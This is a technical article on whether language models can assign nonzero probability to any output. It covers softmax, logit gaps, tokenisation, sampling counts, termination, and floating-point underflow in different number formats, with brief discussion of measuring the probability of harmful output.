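# Can a language model produce any output? Nonzero token probabilities in theory and in floating-point practice

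## What the claim says, and how a model turns scores into text

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece it could write next, then picks one. It computes these probabilities with the softmax function, which always gives a number above zero. Many people conclude from this that a language model can produce any text, including text its developers trained it to avoid.

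Teaching materials state without qualification that every token has a nonzero probability. *Generation* (2023), a chapter of university lecture notes, describes the next-word distribution as "a softmax, which cannot output zero". Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), says that a model which picks at random according to its probabilities "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harmful text, saying that safety training may make a harmful answer extremely unlikely but that its probability is "rarely exactly zero". This claim is weaker than the textbook's because it allows some probabilities to be exactly zero.

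Giving every token a nonzero probability began as a convenience. Older language models counted how often one word followed another and gave zero probability to any combination missing from the training text, so their builders had to add a little probability by hand, which is called smoothing. Softmax made smoothing unnecessary because the exponential function never equals zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) explains. The drawback, according to the lecture notes, is that models now give too much probability to weird choices. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes two remedies, already popular by then, that cut off the unlikely end of the distribution and so set some probabilities back to zero.

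### From scores to probabilities

A model builds its output from a fixed list of text pieces, its vocabulary. Each piece is a token: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

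$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The exponentials of these logits are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so even "that", which has a negative logit, has a positive probability.

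Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 100 to all four scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor, and the factor would cancel. It is therefore simpler to describe a token by its logit gap, the distance $g_i$ between its logit and the highest logit at that step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-g_i}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j}}$$

In the four-word case, the gaps are 0, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.7. The gap of 1.7 makes "that" about 0.18 times as likely as "all". Each additional unit of gap divides a token's probability by about 2.7, so probabilities fall fast, but no finite gap brings them to zero.

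### From one token to a whole text

To write more than one token, the program computes the probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats these steps with the longer text. In the textbook's example, the program picks "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

The loop stops when the program picks a special end-of-text token, which is part of the vocabulary and gets a logit at every step like any other token. Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes on language processing give a second stopping condition, a maximum length.

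The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end-of-text token, each computed from the text before it. The end-of-text token distinguishes the answer "Charles Darwin" from a longer answer that begins the same way, such as "Charles Darwin, in 1859". Since a finite product of positive numbers is positive, if every token always has a positive probability, then so does every complete answer.

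Nazeri and colleagues picture the possible outputs as a tree in which every node has one branch per token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of ten tokens, the tree has about $10^{47}$ paths, and softmax gives every one a positive probability. Many of those paths spell the same text. For example, a vocabulary might contain "Darwin" as one token and also "Dar" and "win" as two. The program that splits text into tokens always splits a given text the same way, but softmax doesn't force the model to use that split when it writes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the model therefore assigns some (typically small) probability to token strings that the program would never produce. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token strings that spell it.

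### Numbers with a smallest positive value

So far the numbers have been real numbers, which can be as small as one likes. With limited precision, small numbers can round to zero, as they do in a figure where Jurafsky and Martin repeat their four-word example at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature divides every logit before softmax, so a value of 0.1 makes the gaps between logits ten times larger. The figure lists the resulting probabilities as 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0. By the formula, "your" should have a probability of about 1.6 in 100,000 and "that" about 4 in 100 million, but the figure rounds to two decimals.

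A computer has more room than that, but still a finite amount. Programs usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation. *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic?* (2020) traces the rules for this form to a 1985 standard. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* lists its three fields: one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent, which sets the scale, and some for the significand, which holds the digits. In base 2 the stored number is $\pm m \times 2^{e-t}$, where $m$ is the significand read as a whole number, $t$ is how many binary digits it may have, and $e$ is the exponent. The exponent has a lowest value $e_{\min}$, because its field has only so many bits, and the smallest positive value of $m$ is 1. The smallest positive number in the format is therefore $2^{e_{\min}-t}$. Higham (2020), in *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?*, uses a toy format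 with $t = 3$ and exponents from −1 to 3, so its smallest positive number is $2^{-4}$, or 1/16. If the exact result of a calculation in this format is 1/50, the usual rule of rounding to the nearest available number gives 0. Higham uses the term underflow for a nonzero number rounding to zero.

Real formats can represent positive numbers much smaller than 1/16, and they divide their bits differently between exponent and significand. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as the common 32-bit format but only 8 significand bits instead of 24, according to *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*. The older 16-bit format, fp16, covers a much narrower range. The logit gap needed to cause underflow depends on which format a program uses and where it uses it.

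We therefore need to distinguish the idealised model from the implemented model, since what is true of one may not be true of the other. The idealised model is the formula computed over real numbers, with tokens sampled exactly from its softmax probabilities. The implemented model is the program that runs, including its number formats, its decoding rule (which determines which tokens may be chosen and with what weights), its sampler (the code that uses random numbers to pick a token) and the random numbers themselves.

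People easily confuse the idealised model with the program that runs it, as the comments under the Alignment Forum post *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics* show. The post argued that the probability of a sequence of tokens shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. One commenter objected that this fails if every step has probability 1. Another answered that "a softmax can never emit a probability of 0 or 1", which is right for the idealised model. The same commenter noted that this does not make the proof valid, because an infinite product of numbers below 1 can stay above zero if the numbers approach 1 fast enough. A defender of the post then argued that, in practice, finite precision keeps every probability some fixed distance below 1. But finite precision belongs to the program, where a probability very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, so the defender had to add,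 in brackets, the assumption that it does not.

### Four meanings of "can produce"

When somebody says that a model can produce a certain output, they may be answering any of these questions:

1. Does the output have a positive probability in the idealised model?
2. Is it reachable, meaning that at least one run of the implemented model can produce it from a stated prompt?
3. Will it appear within N samples, for some stated N?
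4. Is it elicitable, meaning that some prompt makes it likely?

The answers can differ even for a harmless quiz question. Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", which a model should answer with "Charles" and then "Darwin". Can it answer "Charles Dickens"?

In the idealised model it can, because "Dickens" has a positive probability after "Charles" and so does everything else in the answer. Now suppose the program uses greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. "Darwin" wins after "Charles", and it wins again every time anyone repeats the question. "Charles Dickens" is unreachable from this prompt, and a billion attempts would not change that. (The Columbia notes do warn that on large distributed systems small rounding differences can make repeated runs diverge. That could tip a near-tie, but hardly this one.)

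If the same program uses random sampling instead, the wrong answer may become reachable. Suppose it comes up once in a million replies. Somebody who asks a thousand times then has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, so for N = 1,000 the sensible prediction is that it will not appear. A different prompt can still easily elicit the same words. When the prompt asks who wrote *Great Expectations*, "Charles Dickens" becomes the most likely reply, and greedy decoding, which cannot produce those words from the original prompt, gives them on every run.

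The same distinctions apply to harmful text, where they are easier to miss. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. In the idealised model, every harmful answer has a positive probability at both temperatures, because dividing the logits by 0.7 leaves all the exponentials above zero. The lack of harmful answers at 0.7 therefore reflects how rare they were and how many samples the researchers drew, and doesn't show that the model could not produce them.

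Nazeri and colleagues also criticise earlier work that estimated the probability of harmful output by drawing prompts from a dataset, because the chance in those figures came from the choice of prompt. They instead hold the prompt fixed and measure the chance that remains in the sampling. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a low figure for one fixed prompt is no evidence about what the model would produce from a different prompt. One of the Alignment Forum commenters argues that a poor performance on one prompt does not show the limits of the model, just as meeting one person who is bad at mathematics does not show that the laws of physics allow only such people.

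### A five-token example and the order of the checks

Five invented tokens are enough to show where the idealised and implemented models part ways. Take a single step, with one prompt and a vocabulary of only A, B, C, D and E. A has the highest logit, and the others lie below it by these amounts:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0 | 5 | 18 | 30 | 110 |

The gaps fix the whole softmax distribution, so the logits themselves can stay unspecified.

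Whether a program can pick a token such as D depends on several separate steps, which are easiest to check roughly in the order the probability passes through them. The first is the idealised probability, since every later step starts from it. The second is the number format, which may round that probability to zero. The third is the decoding rule, which may discard the token, and the fourth is the random draw, which may have no value that selects it. Together these four checks determine whether an output is reachable from one prompt. A new prompt produces new logits, so the choice of prompt is the fifth check, and the first four must be repeated for each new prompt. Frequency comes last, because estimating how often an output will appear requires first fixing the program, the prompts it will receive and the number of times it will run.

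## Computing the output's probability in the idealised model

In the idealised model, a language model can produce any output. Suppose the network computes a finite logit for every token in a finite vocabulary. The exponential of each logit is positive and finite, and so is the sum of the exponentials. Softmax divides each exponential by this sum, so every token's probability is above zero. It is also below 1 if the vocabulary has at least two tokens, because the other tokens have positive probabilities too. The probability of a complete output is the product of finitely many token probabilities, so it is also positive.

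The proof assumes that every logit is finite and that the output has finite length. A program can violate the first assumption by setting a logit to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, but that step is part of the decoding rule. The second assumption matters when a model might never stop generating tokens.

For the five-token example, the formula gives these values:

| Token | Logit gap | Probability | Natural logarithm of the probability |
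|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| B | 5 | 0.0067 | −5.007 |
| C | 18 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | −18.007 |
| D | 30 | $9.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | −30.007 |
| E | 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | −110.007 |

The exponentials add up to about 1.0067, nearly all of it from A, so dividing by the sum changes little and each probability is close to $e^{-g}$. This approximation works only when one token dominates. If fifty tokens tied for the highest logit, the sum would be at least 50 and every probability would be at most $e^{-g}/50$.

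### A smallest probability for the whole model

So far, a token's probability could still get arbitrarily close to zero as the preceding text varies, without ever reaching it. To rule this out, we need to know how the network computes logits. At each step it produces a final-layer vector $h$. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector $u_i$, and its logit is the dot product $u_i \cdot h$. The logits of tokens $j$ and $i$ therefore differ by $(u_j - u_i) \cdot h$, which is at most the distance between their output vectors times the length of $h$.

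Let $k$ be the largest distance between any two output vectors, $R$ the greatest length $h$ can have, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then no logit gap can exceed $kR$, and for every token after every text

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{(u_j - u_i)\cdot h}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{kR}}$$

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) derives this bound for the end-of-text token of a recurrent network, an older design with the same kind of output layer. The same steps work for any token once $k$ covers every pair of tokens. If $kR$ were 110 and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, no token could have a probability below about $1.7 \times 10^{-53}$.

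The bound is useful only if $R$ is finite. This is easy to show for a model with a limited context, meaning a maximum amount of text it can take into account. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, so there are about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts. Each context produces one final-layer vector. Because there are finitely many vectors, their lengths have a maximum.

Du and colleagues go further for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and prove that $R$ stays finite however long the text grows. Each input vector is the sum of one of finitely many token vectors and a position vector whose entries lie between −1 and 1, so all the inputs fit inside some ball. An attention layer, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, replaces each vector with a weighted average. The weights add up to 1, so the average lies in the ball too, however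 many vectors it covers. The remaining parts of a layer are continuous functions that act on one vector at a time, so they send a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region. After a fixed number of layers, every possible final-layer vector therefore lies in one bounded region that does not depend on the length of the text.

This argument fails for some recurrent networks. They apply the same step for every new token, so the vector can keep growing as the text gets longer.

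### Scoring a chosen output

Anyone with access to a model's logits can compute the probability of a particular output without waiting for the model to write it. The procedure is:

1. Split the chosen output into tokens with the model's tokeniser (the program that turns text into tokens), and add the end-of-text token if the question concerns a complete reply.
2. Feed the prompt and the output into the network together. A transformer computes logits for every position in one pass, each set depending only on the text before it.
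3. At each position in the output, take the logit of the token that actually comes next and subtract $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The result is that token's log-probability.
4. Add the log-probabilities. The exponential of the total is the probability of the output.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and it avoids a product of hundreds of small numbers that could underflow. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, so each additional bit of negative log-probability halves the probability.

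In the textbook example from the previous section, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" then had 0.77. Their log-probabilities are about −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08, and $e^{-1.08}$ is about 0.34. This is the probability that the continuation *begins* with "all the". The probability that it is only those two words is smaller, because it is also multiplied by the probability of the end-of-text token. People who score a harmful sentence usually want the first probability, because a dangerous instruction is still dangerous when a polite paragraph follows it.

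Ordinary text also has a very low probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* scores text in this way on the test portion of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. That portion has 3,761 strings of about 22 words each. The average was 201.0 bits per string for the smallest GPT-2 model and 161.5 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A score of 161.5 bits corresponds to a probability of about $2.4 \times 10^{-49}$. By this measure, a typical English sentence is about seven times less likely than token E, even though language models can clearly write such sentences.

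The two numbers are similar in size but arise differently. The sentence's low probability comes from multiplying moderate probabilities over a couple of dozen or more steps, whereas token E's comes from a single step. The difference matters because a number format that rounds small values to zero acts on the values at each step separately.

### One text, many token strings

The scoring procedure scores only the split that the tokeniser picks, which gives one term in the sum over all the token strings that spell the text. The score is therefore a lower bound on the text's full probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* counts hundreds of token strings that spell "Hello, world" under one tokeniser, and the tokeniser's own split is the most probable of them.

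Tokenisers often choose splits that a person would not. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", and it never produces "Th" followed by "ing", although both are in its vocabulary. A token string is canonical if the tokeniser could have produced it, meaning that decoding the string into text and encoding that text again returns the same tokens.

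Softmax prevents a model from learning to give non-canonical strings zero probability, even though its tokenised training text never contains them. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a small example. The alphabet has two letters, A and B, and the vocabulary has three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". The tokeniser works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits. If it produces the token "A" in the middle of a text, the next letter must be B, because otherwise it would have produced "AA". The correct probability of the next token is therefore exactly zero for "A" and "AA", and exactly 1 for "B".

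Softmax cannot give "B" a probability of exactly 1 or the impossible tokens a probability of exactly 0, however far training widens the logit gap between them. The number of token strings that spell a text but that the tokeniser never produces also grows quickly with the text's length. In this vocabulary, 10,946 token strings spell a run of twenty As, and the tokeniser produces only one of them.

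Each non-canonical string has a small probability, but together these probabilities add up. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* reports that removing the non-canonical strings and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 lowers the average negative log-probability of the Penn Treebank test strings from 161.5 to 160.1 bits for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The drop equals $-\log_2 Z$, where $Z$ is the share of the model's samples that are canonical. A drop of 1.4 bits makes $Z$ about 0.38, so more than half of the complete texts sampled from this model contain at least one split its tokeniser would never make. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the drop is 1.9 bits, so only about 27% of samples are canonical, even with texts limited to 1,024 tokens.

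These figures are strong evidence that softmax's small probabilities can have visible effects, at least when the program samples from the full distribution. They also indicate how much probability the scoring procedure misses, since the Llama model's canonical scores sum to about 0.38 over all possible texts instead of 1. Overall, the scores are too low by a factor of between two and three, which hardly matters for a text with a probability near $10^{-49}$. The error could be much larger for an individual text, especially one with unusual spelling, and such texts can't be identified from the average.

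A long text has too many possible token strings to list them all. Phan and colleagues give a method for tokenisers that take the longest match, in which the number of model runs grows in proportion to the text's length. They illustrate it with the chance that the next three characters are "bee". Either the next token is a longer one that starts with those letters, such as "beer", or it is "b" and the characters after it are "ee", which is a shorter problem of the same kind. The answer is the sum of the two probabilities. The method assumes that non-canonical strings have zero probability, so for a softmax model it leaves out the leakage described above. Unlike scoring one token string, it does count tokens that run past the end of the chosen characters.

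### How many samples it takes

If an output has probability $p$ and every sample is independent, the average number of samples until it first appears is $1/p$. If $W$ is this average, then $W = 1 + (1-p)W$, because the first sample is always drawn and, with probability $1-p$, it fails and the wait starts again. Solving for $W$ gives $W = 1/p$. Drawing $1/p$ samples doesn't guarantee the output, though. For small $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in that many samples is only about 63%.

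In the five-token example, B takes about 149 draws on average to appear, C about 66 million and D about 11 trillion. At a billion draws per second, C would appear in well under a second and D in about three hours. E would need about $6 \times 10^{47}$ draws, or roughly $2 \times 10^{31}$ years at the same speed, which is far longer than the age of the universe. All five tokens have positive probability, so a positive probability does not guarantee that a token will appear in any practical amount of time.

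The same arithmetic applies to whole texts. If a text of 100 tokens averages 2 nats of surprisal per token, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 13.5%, and its log-probability is −200. Its probability is therefore about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$, and the expected number of samples needed to produce it is about $7 \times 10^{86}$, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model whose 100-token replies average 2 nats per token produces a text with a probability near $10^{-87}$ every time it answers. The expected number of samples is this large only when the exact wording is chosen in advance.

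Suppose somebody picks the 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, with every token equally likely. A model that also treats every token as equally likely would give each one a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is a surprisal (negative log probability) of about 11.5 nats. The whole text would have a probability of $10^{-500}$ and would take $10^{500}$ samples on average to produce. A trained model's probabilities also average 1 in 100,000 over the vocabulary, but they are very uneven, and the average logarithm of uneven numbers is below the logarithm of their average. The typical random text therefore has a surprisal of more than 11.5 nats per token under a trained model, or under any other model that gives some tokens higher probabilities than others.

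Both texts are 100 tokens long, so the gap between $10^{87}$ and $10^{500}$ comes entirely from the difference in their per-token probabilities. Neither text would appear word for word in any number of samples that anyone could collect. Questions about harmful output usually concern many wordings with the same content. The probabilities of those wordings add, so the number of samples needed to see one exact wording is a poor guide to the number needed to see the content.

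### Why a positive chance of stopping may not be enough

Every finite output has a positive probability, and so does the end-of-text token at each step, but neither fact guarantees that the model will eventually stop.

Du and colleagues construct a counterexample from a recurrent network with one ordinary token, "a", and an end-of-text token. After $t$ copies of "a", the end-of-text probability is $1/(e^t + 1)$, which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 but never reaches zero. The probability that this idealised model writes "a" forever is the product of its probabilities of continuing at each step, which converges to about 0.298. The probabilities of all the finite texts therefore add up to only about 0.702.

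A second network in the same work has an end-of-text probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, counting from 1. This also shrinks towards zero, but slowly. The chance of continuing past the first $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

which tends to zero, so the network stops with probability 1. (It is in no hurry. The average length of its texts is infinite.)

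The two networks differ in whether their stopping probabilities have a finite sum. Let $q_t < 1$ be the probability of stopping at step $t$, given that the network has not stopped earlier. The probability of never stopping is the product of the factors $1 - q_t$, which is zero exactly when the sum of the $q_t$ is infinite. In the first network the sum is finite, so there is a positive probability of never stopping. In the second the sum behaves like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, so the network stops with probability 1.

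Du and colleagues call a model tight if it stops with probability 1. Let $q_t$ be the probability of stopping at step $t$ given that the text has not stopped before, averaged over all texts of that length in proportion to their probability. They prove that the model is tight if and only if some $q_t$ equals 1 or the $q_t$ have an infinite sum. Computing that average requires going through every text of a given length, which is usually impossible, so they also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. The model is tight if the end-of-text probability at step $t$ is at least $f(t)$, whatever the text so far, and the $f(t)$ have an infinite sum.

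A model that can stop only at every other step, with probability 0.1 each time, is also tight, because its stopping probabilities sum to infinity. A positive stopping probability at every step is therefore not necessary for tightness, and it is not sufficient either.

Transformers satisfy the simpler condition because their final-layer vectors are bounded. This keeps the end-of-text probability at or above some fixed positive number $m$ at every step, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite. Du and colleagues conclude that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Recurrent networks are also tight if a function such as tanh keeps their internal values within limits. This result does not cover the first counterexample, whose values grow without limit. The proof for transformers relies on softmax never giving zero, so it does not cover models that replace softmax with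 a function that can give zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that a transformer stops soon. The chance of still writing after $n$ tokens is at most $(1-m)^n$, and if $m$ were the $1.7 \times 10^{-53}$ from the earlier illustration, the theorem would allow an average length of about $6 \times 10^{52}$ tokens. Real models usually stop far sooner because training makes the end-of-text token likely where a text should end, and programs set a maximum length in case the model keeps going. The guarantee also assumes that the program samples from the softmax probabilities. Du and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can run forever on a tight model if end-of-text is never the most likely token.

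### The semiotic physics proposition

Infinite products also caused a problem in the January 2023 Alignment Forum post on semiotic physics. The post treated a language model as a physical system that moves from token to token, and defined a "token bridge" as a text that starts at one given token and ends at another, such as "cat and a dog". An early version of its first proposition stated that, for any fixed start and end tokens, the probability of a bridge falls steadily and tends to zero as the bridge gets longer.

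One commenter showed that a longer output is not always less probable than a shorter one. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 is shorter than the full count from 1 to 10, but a reasonable model would give the full count a higher probability. Suppose that after 7 the model gives each expected number a probability of 0.9 and a jump straight to 10 a probability of 0.001. The rest of the short sequence then has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the long one has a probability of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Extra tokens add factors to the product, but they can also make the final token far more likely.

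The limit of zero was also wrong, or at least did not follow from what the post assumed. The post required the model to be "non-degenerate" without defining the word, and the commenter took it to mean that no probability equals exactly 1. That condition is too weak to guarantee a limit of zero. For example, a model that has written $n$ zeros in a row, starting from $n = 2$, could write another with probability $1 - 1/n^2$. Every factor is below 1, but the infinite product is exactly 1/2, so half the time the zeros never end. The commenter from the previous section who brought up softmax used $1 - 1/n^{1.001}$ instead, which approaches 1 only slightly faster than $1 - 1/n$, for which the product would be zero.

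The authors accepted the objections and published a corrected version on 21 February. They dropped the fixed end token, so the proposition now compares a text only with the same text plus one more token. This part is true, because multiplying a probability by a factor of at most 1 cannot raise it. They also defined "non-degenerate" properly, as requiring a fixed $\delta > 0$ such that, after almost any text, no token has a probability above $1 - \delta$. Apart from a finite number of exceptional steps, a text of $B$ tokens then has a probability of at most about $(1-\delta)^B$, which tends to zero as $B$ grows.

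The repaired proposition holds for models that meet the new condition, but its authors were unsure whether real models do, noting that a model caught in a strong repeating loop might not. One commenter suspected that a finite context and a final softmax would be enough to meet the condition, and the lower bound on token probabilities proves this for the idealised model. If every token always has a probability of at least $m$, the other $V - 1$ tokens together have at least $(V-1)m$, so no token can exceed $1 - (V-1)m$. The same is true of an idealised transformer with unlimited context, by Du and colleagues' argument. In both cases, even a strong loop has a fixed minimum chance of breaking at every step.

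With the illustrative figures above, that minimum is about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ per step, which on its own would allow a loop to last for some $10^{47}$ tokens. The post describes the beginning of such a loop in an OpenAI model called ada, which was generating coin flips as zeros and ones. After four or five identical results in a row, the model kept predicting the same result with a probability close to 1, and the probability of the all-zeros sequence fell far more slowly than it would for a fair coin.

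## Checking whether the number format turns the probability into zero

In the idealised model, token E has a probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. A program can pick E only if this probability stays above zero when the program computes and stores it. Whether it does depends on E's logit gap, the number format, and where in the calculation the program uses that format.

### How a program computes softmax

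Programs rarely compute softmax directly from the logits because exponentials grow so fast. In float32, the common 32-bit format, the exponential of any logit above about 88.7 is too large to store, so it becomes infinity. In float16 (fp16), this happens above about 11. Softmax may then divide infinity by infinity, which doesn't give a usable probability.

Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, analyse the standard way around this, which is to subtract the highest logit before exponentiating. In exact arithmetic the subtraction changes nothing, because only differences between logits matter. The program then works as follows:

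1. Subtract the highest logit from every logit. The top token now has 0, and every other token has minus its logit gap.
2. Exponentiate. The top token gets 1, and the others get numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Add up the exponentials. The sum is at least 1, so, as *TwinTURBO* (2025) notes, the program never divides by zero.
4. Divide each exponential by the sum.

A zero usually arises in step 2, when a token's gap is so large that its exponential rounds to zero. Step 4 can also produce a zero when it divides an exponential that was barely large enough to store. After softmax, a probability can still round to zero if the program converts the probabilities to a narrower format before it samples.

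Blanchard and his co-authors call underflow in step 2 "harmless" because they are concerned with the accuracy of the sum, and a term too small to store makes no difference to a sum that already contains a 1. But the token whose term underflowed now has a probability of zero, because its probability is that term divided by the sum.

A recorded probability of 1 doesn't prove that every other token has probability zero. Suppose there are only two tokens, whose logits differ by 18. The exponential of −18 is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and adding it to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1. The top token therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, while the other keeps its $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

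### The gap at which each format underflows

The smallest positive number in a format is $2^{e_{\min}-t}$, where $t$ is the number of significand bits and $e_{\min}$ the lowest exponent. Rounding to the nearest available number gives zero for anything up to half of that. The exponential of a token with gap $g$ therefore becomes zero when $e^{-g} \leq 2^{e_{\min}-t-1}$, which means when $g$ reaches

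$$g^* = (t - e_{\min} + 1)\ln 2$$

For float32, $t$ is 24 and $e_{\min}$ is −125, so the threshold is $150 \ln 2$, or about 104. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap at which the exponential becomes zero | The same, without subnormal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| bfloat16 | $9.2 \times 10^{-41}$ | 92.9 | 87.3 |
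| float32 | $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ | 104.0 | 87.3 |
| float64 | $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ | 745.1 | 708.4 |

The last column is for programs that do not use subnormal numbers, the smallest nonzero numbers in a format. Subnormal numbers have fewer significant digits than the rest because their significands begin with zeros. Some hardware leaves them to software, which can slow a program down, so some programs flush them to zero. Blanchard and colleagues note that Intel's specification of bfloat16 omits them.

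Most of the difference between the formats' underflow thresholds comes from the number of exponent bits. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32, and its threshold is only 11 lower. Float16 has the same total number of bits as bfloat16 but fewer exponent bits, and it underflows at a gap less than a fifth as large.

These thresholds apply to the exponential in step 2. If the exponentials add up to $S$, dividing by $S$ lowers the threshold by about $\ln S$. When one token dominates, $S$ is close to 1 and the division barely changes the threshold. If fifty tokens tie for the highest logit, $\ln 50$ is 3.9, and the float16 threshold drops from 17.3 to 13.4. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\ln S$ cannot exceed 11.5, so a float32 softmax that keeps subnormal numbers never assigns zero probability to a token whose gap is below about 92.

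Temperature matters more. A temperature of 0.1 makes every gap between logits ten times larger, so a token's probability underflows to zero in float32 once its original gap from the highest logit reaches 10.4.

Rounding can also make a token more likely when its gap is just inside the threshold. The exponential of −17 is about $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$, which float16 rounds up to $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, so a token with a gap of 17 comes out about 44% more likely than it should be.

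### The five tokens in three formats

At a temperature of 1, when the program does the whole softmax in one format, the five tokens come out like this:

| Token | Logit gap | float32 | bfloat16 | float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | positive | positive | positive |
| B | 5 | positive | positive | positive |
| C | 18 | positive | positive | 0 |
| D | 30 | positive | positive | 0 |
| E | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

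Rounding E's probability to zero makes no practical difference, since nobody could draw enough samples to see E. It does make a difference for C, which a program with a float32 softmax should produce about once in 66 million draws and a program with a float16 softmax would never produce.

The result depends on which step of the program uses float16. If the network produces float16 logits and the program converts them to float32 before softmax, the conversion is exact and the program loses only E. If the program computes softmax in float32 and then stores the probabilities in float16, it loses C and D at that last step. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) calls this kind of difference a rounding-location mismatch. Its example is two programs that apply the same two operations, but one program rounds the intermediate result to bfloat16 and the other keeps it in float32.

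### Why log-softmax keeps what softmax loses

The scoring procedure in the previous section works with log-probabilities, and these hardly ever underflow. A program can compute them without computing the probability first:

$$\log p_i = -g_i - \log \sum_j e^{-g_j}$$

For token E this gives −110.007, which all four formats can store at least approximately. The program uses E's exponential only as a term in the sum, where rounding it to zero does no harm. *TwinTURBO* recommends the formula for training, where an infinite loss would ruin the calculation.

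A program that computes softmax first and then takes the logarithm gets log 0 for token E, which the floating-point standard defines as minus infinity. Computing the log probability directly from the same logits can instead give −110.007.

A finite log-probability thus describes the idealised model and does not show that the implemented model can pick the token. If the sampler needs ordinary probabilities as weights, it has to exponentiate the log-probability, and E becomes zero again. The 2019 version of SciPy, a widely used scientific library, computed softmax this way. Blanchard and colleagues found that this variant tends to be less accurate than dividing by the sum, because a large absolute error in the exponent can become a large relative error in the result. Both methods underflow at practically the same gap.

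### A long text can underflow without being unreachable

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The probability of the whole text is $0.3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-53}$, which is too small for float32. A program that multiplied the probabilities in float32 would reach zero at the 87th token.

The text is still easy to sample. At each step the program uses only the probabilities for the next token, and 0.3 is far too large to underflow. The program never computes the product of the probabilities across steps, which float32 cannot store. Adding the log-probabilities instead gives the logarithm of that product, about −120.4.

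Ordinary English sentences have probabilities in this range. The typical Penn Treebank sentence in the previous section had a probability of about $2.4 \times 10^{-49}$, which float32 rounds to zero. If code prints a probability of 0 for a whole sentence, it most likely multiplied the token probabilities instead of adding their logarithms.

A program can produce a string of tokens unless it gives one of them a probability of zero at its step. For example, if token E comes third and has a probability of zero after the first two tokens, the program cannot produce that string, however likely the other tokens are. It may still produce the same text through another token string that spells it. A text is unreachable from a given prompt only if every token string that spells it includes a token with a probability of zero. Scoring the tokeniser's own split checks only one of those strings.

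### Rounding moves logits without removing tokens

The number format also limits the precision of the logits. Bfloat16 has 8 significand bits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. A logit of 20.05 becomes 20, and a logit of 20.07 becomes 20.125. The spacing doubles to 0.25 between 32 and 64. Float16 has three more significand bits, so its values between 16 and 32 are about 0.016 apart.

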